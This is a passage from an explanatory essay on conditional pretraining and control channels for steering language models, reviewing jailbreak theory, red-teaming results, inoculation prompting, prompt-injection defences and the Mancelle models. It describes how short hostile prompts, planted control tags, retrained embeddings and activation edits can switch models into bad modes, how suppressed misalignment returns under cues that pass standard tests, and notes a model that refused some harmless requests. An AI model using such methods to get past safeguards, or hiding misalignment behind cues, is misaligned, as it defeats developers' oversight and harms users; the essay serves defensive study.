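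Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of the odds example. They rate the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ can be tiny but not zero. The theorem needs two further assumptions. After any prompt whatsoever, the bad part's average rating must be at most some negative number $\gamma$. And the two parts must stay distinguishable, so that each sentence written by the bad part favours it over the good part by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of

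$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model's average rating is below $\gamma + \epsilon$. With the numbers from the table ($\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = \log 4$) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives six sentences. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0001 raises this to just over nine.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They finetuned a copy to behave badly, used it as a stand-in for $P_-$, and fed text sampled from it to the original. Their estimates of $\log(1/\alpha)$ across the models and behaviours they tested were between 18 and 30, so the bad part's weight is at most 1 in 65 million. Yet about three sentences were enough to bring out the bad behaviour. With $\beta$ between 5 and 20, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by at least 148. These estimates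 are rough because a finetuned copy is not a true component of the original model, but the original model did switch that quickly.

The paper's other theorems show that several common defences only delay the attack. Placing well-behaved text before the user's prompt increases the length the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of that text. In the Llama experiment, the default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Sampling $n$ answers and keeping the best adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the length needed. In a conversation, the model's polite replies increase the total amount the attacker has to write.

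The theorem fits a document tag well. The tag lowers $\alpha$, and the rest of the argument goes through as before.

The argument covers a fresh tag on every segment only if the bad part of the model misbehaves after any prompt. Treating the model as a mixture of a better part and a worse one assumes almost nothing, since any distribution can be split that way. But if the prompt always ends with a good tag, the assumption about misbehavior fails for an ideal model. Hostile authors also wrote some acceptable sentences, and only those got good tags. So even the bad part would write an acceptable sentence after a good tag, and the attacker would have no reliably bad part to bring out.

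This escape works only for behaviour that the scorer measures, and only to the extent that the model has learned the tags. A real network gives abuse some probability even after a good tag, so one could describe it as a mixture in which a very small part is unaffected by the tags. If that part meets the theorem's conditions, an attacker could strengthen it with a prompt in which abuse repeatedly follows good tags. Wolf and colleagues tested chat and base models without control tokens, so they did not estimate how long such a prompt would have to be.

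They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model, and they conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct. An attacker would then start with a lower probability of bad behaviour, but each sentence of the prompt would raise it more. Tagging documents is also meant to make modes distinct, so it could have the same side effect.

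### The Waluigi argument

The argument so far has relied only on hostile sentences. Friendly sentences are weaker evidence of the writer's character, because a villain pretending to be nice writes them too. Cleo Nardo built a well-known argument on this asymmetry in the forum post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game hero Luigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to draw out the exact opposite.

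Nardo gives three reasons. Rules usually appear where people break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants is a sign that someone there will discuss them. Specifying a character takes a lot of information, but specifying its opposite then takes very little more. Stories with a hero also usually contain a villain with the reverse traits. Nardo then argues that the bad character is an attractor, a state that the model tends to fall into and not leave. One villainous line permanently rules out the honest character, but polite lines never rule out a villain who is pretending to be honest, so a long enough conversation should end with the villain.

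Commenters on the post found a mistake in that last step. Suppose an honest character always writes A, a pretender writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the honest character. The chance of ever seeing a B is at most 50%, however long the conversation lasts, because half the time the character is honest.

Nardo accepted that this was probably right, but other commenters defended part of the argument by pointing out that a model can read only a limited amount of text. If it reads only the last ten letters, the pretender's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B must eventually appear. If the pretender writes only B from then on, the honest character never comes back. But this may take a long time, because at that minimum the next letter is a B only about once in 2,050 tries. With a window of 100 letters, the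 pretender's probability could fall below 1 in $10^{30}$. This version of the argument therefore matters mainly for short contexts, or for pretenders who almost never slip by writing a B. Nardo later agreed that the switch is not inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

The evidence for the effect was weak. Nardo cited published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not become polite again, but people tend to publish the strangest conversations they have. One commenter had never seen such a switch and suspected the examples were cherry-picked.

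*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply from September 2023, argues that training a model towards a simple property should not make the opposite easier to elicit, as long as the training data already contains both. Toxicity and code style seem to be such properties. Conditional training creates a more direct problem, because it teaches the model a token for the opposite.

Nardo also argued that any assurance in a prompt is itself part of the text. If a prompt describes a character with an IQ of 9,000 and adds that everything in the story is true, the model may treat that assurance as part of the fiction. A sentence label such as Prabhumoye and colleagues' "This is a non-toxic post" may be unreliable for the same reason, since people on the web can write such a sentence above a toxic post. A control token is more trustworthy because a program added it to the training text by a fixed rule,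 and no web author could use it ironically or to lie. The token loses that advantage when a developer puts it in front of a hostile prompt, because the label is then false.

### Korbak and colleagues' red-teaming

Korbak and colleagues tested their 124-million-parameter models against an automated adversary, a procedure known as red-teaming. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote the hostile prompts. Starting from a pool of existing prompts, each round had three steps:

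1. Score each prompt in the pool by the average penalty of 512 answers from the target model.
2. Draw four prompts from the pool, favouring those with high scores.
3. Show the four to InstructGPT and ask for another like them, 20 times over, then add the results to the pool.

The researchers ran ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task. For the conditional models, the program put a good tag before the hostile prompt and blocked the bad tag in the answer.

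On toxicity and personal data, the average score of the conditional models after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than that of the ordinary models. Using tags from the start of training also helped. On personal data, the model trained this way took ten rounds to reach the score that a model only finetuned with tags had after one. But the average rose with each round and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Ten rounds add only about 200 prompts, so an attacker who ran more rounds would presumably raise the score further.

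The most successful single prompts give a less favourable picture:

| Task | Worst score, ordinary training | Worst score, conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style (prompt and answer scored together) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The tag greatly reduced toxicity. The ordinary model gave toxic responses to its worst prompt almost every time, while the conditional model's score of 0.16 would correspond to about one toxic response in six.

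On the other two tasks, the conditional model's worst prompt scored worse than the ordinary model's. For personal data, the worst prompts were lists of made-up email addresses. A score of 0.058 means one item of personal data every 17 characters, about the length of one address, so the model was probably continuing the list. That may not have exposed anyone's real details, but it shows that the context overrode the tag. For code, part of the score comes from the prompt itself, which the adversary can make very untidy. But a tidy answer of any length would have lowered the average, so the model probably continued in the same style. Each figure comes from the most successful prompt of a random search, so the differences could be partly luck.

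The researchers tuned the adversary's settings to get the highest scores from the ordinary model. The same settings may have been less effective against the conditional model, which would make the tag look stronger than it is.

Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of bad text instead of marking it with a control token, resisted the toxicity attack best by a wide margin. Its worst listed prompt scored 0.008. The advantage also held on a fixed set of difficult prompts, so it was not an artifact of the search. On personal data, however, unlikelihood training was the least robust method. The toxicity result suggests that a model is harder to push into a bad mode when it has none readily available, but the training also damaged the model's general language ability.

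### Why blocking the bad tag is not enough

Blocking the "bad" control token stops the model from generating that token. It does not change the parameters that produce abusive text, and the context can still lead the model to write such text without the token.

For toxicity and personal data, InstructGPT was instructed to write incomplete sentences, so the target model began its answer in the middle of a hostile sentence. In training, tags appeared only between sentences, so the model would finish that sentence before any tag could appear. The rest of the sentence could be a large part of the answer, which was 10 to 64 tokens long.

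At the next sentence boundary, the model might give the bad tag a probability of 98%, the good tag 1%, and an ordinary word 1% (the numbers are invented). With the bad tag blocked, a good tag and an untagged sentence are equally likely. If the sentence is untagged, an ideal model writes segment $x$ with probability

$$p(x \mid h) = p(\text{good} \mid h)\, p(x \mid \text{good}, h) + p(\text{bad} \mid h)\, p(x \mid \text{bad}, h).$$

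After a hostile prompt, $p(\text{bad} \mid h)$ is close to 1, so generating without a control token is almost the same as generating in the bad mode. The model was also trained on such cases, because some of the few untagged sentences in its training data were abuse following abuse.

The red-teaming therefore mostly tested whether an early tag could outweigh later text. It did not test the stronger guarantee, which requires the program to end the hostile prompt at a sentence boundary and insert a good tag before every sentence of the answer. A chat format makes this easy because the answer always starts a new sentence. Korbak and colleagues' method for code samples comes close, but it allows a good tag before each line without forcing one.

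### Behaviour that leaks out of its condition

Finetuning experiments from 2025 and 2026 also provide evidence on how well a model keeps one condition separate from another. They use inoculation prompting, a method introduced by *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) and a parallel project in Anthropic's fellows programme. The method is for training data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, and at test time leaves that instruction out.

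In a toy case from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The instruction works much like a tag that marks bad text, since the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction.

The separation can work very well by default. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested inoculation prompting on 6.9-billion-parameter models, including two trained on the kind of alignment documents that Tice and colleagues studied. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The alignment documents made no measurable difference to its effectiveness.

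But the model has still learned the behaviour. In one experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* finetuned models on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious and evil. The models behaved well with no system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A shorter prompt calling the model evil brought the misalignment back. Prompts saying that the model writes insecure code, or even *secure* code, also brought it back to some degree.

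*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with two other remedies, diluting the bad data with harmless data and finetuning on good behaviour afterwards. Models given any of the three remedies can pass standard tests and still be misaligned when certain cues appear. With the right cue, they are as broadly misaligned as models that had no remedy. The study warns that developers may be unable to list these cues in advance.

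A prompt for secure code can trigger bad behaviour, perhaps because the model represents it much like the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activations that different prompts produce just before the model answers. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the training prompt, the more strongly it tended to bring back the suppressed behaviour. Similarity of activations predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity of wording did. This suggests that ordinary text can set off a conditional behaviour if the model represents it similarly enough to the original condition.

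Such a neighbourhood might be smaller for a control token, which has no everyday meaning and which users don't write by accident. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) comes closest to testing this by using a newly trained word as the label. On sports and finance data, replacing the word with another trained one hardly changed the leakage, meaning how much of the unwanted behaviour appeared when the word was absent. On a set of Python problems, however, four different words gave leakage scores between 0.044 and 0.137, a much wider spread than across repeated training runs with the same word. Leakage was greatest in models whose activations had shifted most towards recklessness even without the word. The study attributes leakage to whatever the model learned of the trait without attaching it to a label. Korbak and colleagues' model might have a similar problem if it learned part of its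 toxicity from words and subjects rather than from the bad tag.

The meaning of the instruction may matter less than expected. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can confine a behaviour to contexts that contain the prompt. This supports the idea that a meaningless token can separate modes, but it also means that wanted behaviour may appear only when the prompt is present. Rewording the prompt during training sometimes restored the wanted behaviour, but it often weakened the suppression of the unwanted behaviour too. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from this confinement. Confinement cannot explain the whole effect, since *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts asking for the trait worked better than placebo prompts,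 and that some of the protection remained even with the instruction present at test time.

Other work tries to sharpen the boundary. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in training examples under prompts that do not ask for the trait, including prompts that negate the request. Leaving out either of two kinds of negation increased leakage on average, so a model apparently needs examples of what does not count as the condition. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and claims fewer surprising triggers. It also reports that many inoculation prompts fail to produce the behaviour they name in a model that hasn't yet been finetuned, possibly because the model refuses, so these prompts are poor labels from the start.

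Conditional pretraining has an advantage over ordinary inoculation. When every finetuning example carries the same instruction, the model has no contrasting examples from which to learn where the condition ends. In conditional pretraining, a web page often contains good and bad sentences side by side, each tagged as such. This should help the model distinguish the two modes more sharply, though confirming it would require comparing leakage between the two methods.

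Even a control token that prevents every switch of mode does not guarantee a good answer. Inoculation prompting has the same limitation. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on false claims about greatest common divisors. Inoculation was supposed to stop the models from agreeing with the user, but it rarely led them to correct the mistake.

### Who can set the tags

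A model trained with good and bad tags can produce bad text in response to a single token. How useful this is to an attacker depends on how specific the bad tag is. The bad tag in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity models covered so much harmless text that it should give an attacker little more than ordinary web text. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a tag applied to only the worst 1% of text could make such text up to a hundred times as likely. A tag that specific would also be a better warning signal for the developer.

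Safe text in SafeLM's corpus never contains the warning tag, so a user who could insert the tag would give the model near-conclusive evidence that it was reading unsafe text. Someone who controlled decoding could also reverse Safe Beam Search to keep the continuations with the highest tag probabilities.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent some of this by ensuring that its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, never turns text typed by a user into a control token. The same rule has to apply to web pages and files that the model reads, because an attacker could hide a tag there. If tags get through, the attacker can request the bad mode or write a prompt full of good tags followed by abuse. That prompt would suggest to the model that the good tag means something else in this document, which is the attack that Wolf and colleagues' theorem points to.

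None of these precautions help once the weights are public. The developer could delete the bad tag from the vocabulary before release, but the rest of the network would still have the bad mode. In a model the size of Korbak and colleagues', the tag's embedding has only 768 numbers, and someone with a few examples of toxic text could train a replacement. A separate encoder for the control signal would keep users of a hosted model from typing the tag, but anyone with the weights could still set the signal.

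## A control channel that the text cannot write to

A control token is in the same sequence as the text it is supposed to control. Its internal representation depends on everything before it, so a good tag inserted after a page of abuse is affected by that abuse. A tag at the start of the prompt avoids this problem, but it competes with all the later text for influence. Castillo and colleagues propose taking the condition out of the text. In their Mancelle models, a separate encoder processes the condition, and the part of the model that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it.

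Engineers have fixed similar problems this way before. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2,600-hertz tone on the voice line. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, so callers could blow it into the handset and phone for free. Moving the control signals to a separate channel stopped this.

### Separation after pretraining

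StruQ applies this lesson to finished base models. It puts the developer's instruction and outside data in separate slots, with reserved tokens at the boundary, and a program deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens. Chen and colleagues then finetuned Llama and Mistral models on examples where the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it. Every hand-written attack they tried on the finetuned models succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated attack that uses the model's gradients still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and they acknowledge that their system is not fully secure.

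In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's message above the user's, and the user's above text from web pages and tools. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they usually trained the model to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the new training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

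With both methods, the model still has to infer from markers and context which words are instructions. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction into every token. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, $(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$, so the word "delete" in an email starts with a different representation from "delete" in an instruction. The researchers finetuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. On one test, the average success rate of instructions hidden in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on another it fell only from 45% to 36%. The program has to know beforehand which text is data, and the experiments cover only single exchanges.

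These methods haven't solved the problem. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still gives the common diagnosis that models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data. All three methods also begin with a model pretrained without a division between instructions and data, whereas the Mancelle models have it from the start.

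### Conditions from a sparse autoencoder

In place of good and bad tags, Castillo and colleagues describe the content and style of each passage. They get the descriptions from another language model by means of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations $a$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_n$:

$$a \approx \sum_n h_n d_n.$$

For any one token, almost all the $h_n$ are zero. Because the network can use only a few directions at a time, many of them come to represent something recognisable, such as legal language or text about insects. Researchers call these directions features.

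The autoencoder that Castillo and colleagues used has 65,536 features and reads the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Many of the features are uninterpretable or nearly duplicate one another. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reviewed each feature's description and examples, and 16,261 features passed both this review and a filter that removed very rare and very common ones. The researchers checked 150 features by hand, and their judgments matched Luna's about 80% of the time. They then merged features with similar descriptions and chose the groups that best covered the corpus, with a limit of 100 active groups per segment. The larger model, Mancelle-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, uses 844 of these groups, called units, covering 7,208 features.

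The training corpus is educational web text in segments of 128 Gemma tokens. Gemma reads each segment separately from the rest of its document, so the label describes that segment alone. A unit is active if any of its features fires anywhere in the segment. The label lists some active units as positive and some inactive ones as negative, about a dozen of each on average. The number varies so that the model doesn't come to depend on a list of fixed length. A segment of the forum page from the earlier sections might have the positive units "programming errors" and "insults" and the negative unit "mortgages". (These labels are invented.)

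The encoder turns the list into vectors. Every layer of the decoder, which generates the text, receives these vectors through cross-attention, which attends to the encoder's output instead of to earlier words. The decoder has no connection back to the encoder. Each segment has its own label, so the condition is as up to date as it would be with a tag on every line.

The separate encoder would not change the predictions of a perfectly trained model, because the best prediction from a given text and condition is the same however the model receives the condition. The encoder can help only because real networks learn imperfectly and because users can't type into it.

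### Making the condition worth reading

The decoder has a reason to read a label only if the label adds something to the text so far. If $C$ is that text, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its label, the amount added is

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid C)}_{\text{text alone}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(Y \mid C, F)}_{\text{text and label}} \;=\; I(Y; F \mid C),$$

which is known as conditional mutual information.

The first term measures how hard the segment is to predict from the text alone, and the second measures how hard it is to predict from the text and the label together. These are the lowest average losses a decoder can approach without and with the label, so their difference is how much using the channel can lower the best achievable loss.

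The reward is low on ordinary documents, since a page about mortgages mostly stays on mortgages. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the corpus at 15% of the segment boundaries, 63 million places in all, and shuffled the continuations, so that a page about mortgages might turn into one about wasps. At these splices, the negative units are those that were active in the original continuation and are missing from the new one, so the label might amount to "wasps, not mortgages".

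Suppose there are 100 topics and every unspliced page stays on one of them. Without splicing, a label naming the next segment's topic adds no information. If 15% of boundaries lead to one of the other 99 topics at random, the label adds about 1.6 bits per boundary on average. Nearly 90% of that comes from the splices, where the context suggests the old topic but the label always gives the correct new one.

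In practice, splicing mattered less than this example suggests. In models with about 400 million parameters, it improved steering at full strength by 12% and had little effect on resistance to attack. A label probably carries enough information in ordinary documents too, because even when a page sticks to its subject, the earlier text doesn't determine which examples or arguments come next.

The full training loss has a second part:

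$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big[\, b_i \log q_i + (1 - b_i) \log (1 - q_i) \,\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-token loss, with the labels as extra input. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$, written here for one segment, trains an extra decoder output to predict which of the $M = 844$ units will be active in the next segment. The model gives unit $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being active, and $b_i$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not.

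When nobody is steering, the model uses these predictions to make its own labels. In training, the labels came from the text the model had to predict, which doesn't exist yet at inference. The model instead predicts the units of the next segment, feeds the most and least likely ones to the encoder as the label, writes the segment and repeats. This label comes from the preceding text and adds no information to it, so it can't improve the predictions, but it gives the decoder the kind of input it was trained with.

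A developer steers the model by blending these predictions with a target or replacing them with it. The developer can set the target by comparing the units in texts with and without the desired concept, or by writing a one-sentence description that a small trained network translates into units.

### Trying to remove the steering

Castillo and colleagues tested steering with AxBench, a benchmark that pairs concepts with unrelated questions. One example pairs financial terms about loans and mortgages with the question of why Kobe beef is so expensive. With steering at full strength, Mancelle-3B generated an answer that described the cost as "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan" and wrongly stated that the beef typically comes from Argentina. The output contained a similar mistake with steering almost off, so the error probably comes from the model's weak knowledge.

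GPT-5.6 Luna gave each reply separate ratings from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. Luna gave the same concept rating as human raters 60% of the time, and two human raters gave the same rating 54% of the time. This level of agreement is tolerable when averaging over many replies but poor for judging a single reply.

The main baselines were two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, whose prompts asked for the concept. Both had trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, while Mancelle-3B had trained on about 500 billion, mostly repeats from a corpus of 54 billion. Without an attack, Mancelle-3B showed the concept about as strongly as the two prompted models but scored much lower on fluency (0.97, against 1.57 for Qwen and 1.45 for SmolLM3).

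Mancelle-3B had another advantage in its post-training, which included 361,000 conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini answered an ordinary question through an unrelated theme. This is close to what AxBench tests. To see how much those conversations helped, the researchers also used them to finetune two versions of Pythia, an older 2.8-billion-parameter model. One version received the concept as an instruction in its prompt, and the other received a list of Mancelle's units.

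The attackers tried to suppress the concept by adding text after the question. In the first attack, a language model proposed up to eight additions for each concept and kept those that lowered the concept rating. In the second, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model for each concept. They counted a concept as broken if its rating fell by at least half a point while the reply stayed reasonably fluent. In the third, an attacker with access to the weights adjusted the embeddings of four artificial tokens.

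| Model and steering | Concept rating before | After first attack | Share kept | Concepts the trained attacker broke | Share kept with artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, target from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, target from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, finetuned with an instruction | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
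| Pythia, finetuned with a list of units | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

Unsteered replies have a concept rating of nearly 0.3, so the first attack removed essentially all the steering from the two prompted models. This result is less damning than it looks, because the attack mostly asked the model to avoid the concept, and a model that follows instructions well would reasonably obey a later request in the same prompt. Mancelle-3B may have resisted partly because it is worse at following instructions.

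The finetuned Pythia models are a fairer comparison, and they kept most of their steering under the first attack. The version with an instruction ended with a higher rating than Mancelle-3B, 1.41 against 1.23. Mancelle-3B's advantage is much clearer under the harder attacks. The trained attacker broke nearly half of the concepts in the same Pythia model, and the artificial tokens lowered its rating to 0.56, compared with 1.06 for Mancelle-3B. The artificial tokens work by adjusting embeddings, which doesn't depend on whether the model follows written requests, so their result is the best evidence that Mancelle-3B's condition is harder to override.

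### The 400-million-parameter control

Pythia and Mancelle-3B differ in corpus and architecture as well as in conditioning, so Castillo and colleagues trained a smaller pair on the same data with the same recipe. Mancelle-400M has 412 million parameters, and the control, an ordinary decoder, has 399 million. Mancelle-400M had a concept rating between 1.25 and 1.50 after each of the attacks through the input, while no method of steering the control rated above 0.83 after them. The control kept about the same share of its steering, but its ratings were already low before the attacks, at no more than 0.91 for any method.

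This control is incomplete. It was also trained on the steered conversations, but apparently without the concept in the prompt, so nothing in its input showed where the answers' themes came from. Adding the concept sharply raised Pythia's unattacked rating, from 0.45 to 1.61. The control was also pretrained without the feature labels. To test whether the separate encoder matters, researchers would have to compare the model that uses it with one that reads the same labels as ordinary tokens before every segment. Without that comparison, the robustness could come from pretraining on rich labels, from the encoder or from both.

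Conditioning may also reduce general ability. Mancelle-3B scored slightly below the finetuned Pythia without steering on a set of standard tests (0.317 against 0.338 on an average where guessing scores 0), which Castillo and colleagues attribute to the repeated training data. Repetition is not a sufficient explanation, because the control at 400 million parameters trained on the same documents for the same number of steps and scored 0.221, while Mancelle-400M scored only 0.154. On a set of programming problems, the control solved 10.4% and Mancelle-400M 1.2%. Mancelle-400M's smaller decoder doesn't explain the gap either, since a second control with an identical decoder and no encoder scored 0.213 on the average. The loss from conditioning may shrink with scale or with better post-training, which helped Mancelle-3B considerably.

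### Ways around the channel

Text can't write to the encoder, but the decoder still combines the condition with the text in its activations. An attacker who can change those activations can weaken the condition. Subtracting the concept's direction from the activations could lower Mancelle-3B's concept rating by 39% while the replies kept at least 80% of their fluency. With the same fluency requirement, the reduction was 11% for the prompted Qwen and 16% for the prompted SmolLM3.

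Each token in the Mancelle models has extra vectors that feed into the attention layers. A stronger attack set these vectors freely for four artificial tokens, which lowered Mancelle-3B's concept rating from 1.33 to 0.38. No real token has the vectors the attacker chose, so a user can't carry out this attack by typing. Someone with enough access to carry it out could also change the condition directly.

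The model's own predictions are a more practical weakness. When nobody steers, the model predicts each segment's label from the preceding text, so the text does write to the channel indirectly. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate these predictions but expect this to require access to the weights. That seems optimistic, since the predictions are supposed to depend on the text. A long abusive passage should lead the model to predict more abuse and then condition on that prediction, so the text could still switch the model's mode.

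The attacks hardly tested this route, because they were run with steering at full strength, where a fixed target replaces the predictions. Intermediate strengths offer little control. On a scale from 0 to 6, the concept rating was 0.27 with no steering, 0.37 at strength 3, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. A developer who wants the model to stay polite but choose its own subject matter would need to fix some units and leave the rest to prediction, and the attacks didn't test that.

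### Refusing a harmful request

The attackers in these tests wanted to remove a theme, such as mortgages, from harmless answers. If a model keeps the theme under pressure, that doesn't show it would refuse to help with a crime. Someone who wants harmful instructions doesn't care about the theme and might accept instructions that include it.

A fixed condition also suits a theme better than it suits a refusal, because the theme should appear in every answer, while a model that always refuses is useless. Something has to read each request and decide whether to set the condition for refusal, and an attacker can try to deceive it. A separate classifier could make that decision, and the channel would ensure that the model carries it out. That would still be useful, because a user could no longer persuade the model to answer after the classifier had chosen refusal.

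Units that describe content may be a poor basis for the decision, because a chemistry safety course and instructions for a poison could activate many of the same units, and a developer would want only the safety course.

### Choosing the vocabulary before the values

With binary tags, a developer who later changes the definition of good text has to retrain the model. Castillo and colleagues' answer is to train on a broad vocabulary of descriptions and choose among them afterwards. The labels describe a text without ranking it, so two developers could use the same model to request different kinds of text. Rallio described a looser version of this idea, in which a finetuned model reads about 2,000 words of a document and writes descriptive labels for it.

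This postpones the choice of values, but the developer still has to choose the vocabulary in advance. The 844 units depend on which features the autoencoder found in Gemma, which of them Luna classified as interpretable, and which groups best covered a corpus of educational text. The filter removed features that appear in fewer than 1 in 100,000 segments. If a rare kind of manipulation has no unit of its own, the developer can only approximate it with a combination of others, and the gap may go unnoticed until the model is in use.

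Descriptions in plain English are another weak point. When Castillo and colleagues described a concept as something to avoid, the model wrote about it more, because the translation into units captured the concept but not the negation. A developer who typed "no insults" into this interface could therefore get more insults. Reversing the target vector did steer the model away from the concept.

The company Guide Labs has built a broad vocabulary into a model in a different way. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that users of the company's 8-billion-parameter model can add, suppress and combine concepts at inference without retraining. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, more than 84% of the contribution to each predicted token passes through the model's concept module. This gives reason to expect that changing the concepts will affect the output, but it doesn't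 show whether hostile text can undo those changes.

Labelling text with a broad vocabulary also takes a lot of compute. For Mancelle-3B, labelling took only 5–10% of the compute because the model went through the labelled text nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as pretraining. The share would be smaller for a larger model, since the compute needed to label a token depends on Gemma's size, not the size of the model being trained. At 30 billion parameters it would be roughly 5%, provided that features from a 4-billion-parameter model are still detailed enough to steer a model several times its size.
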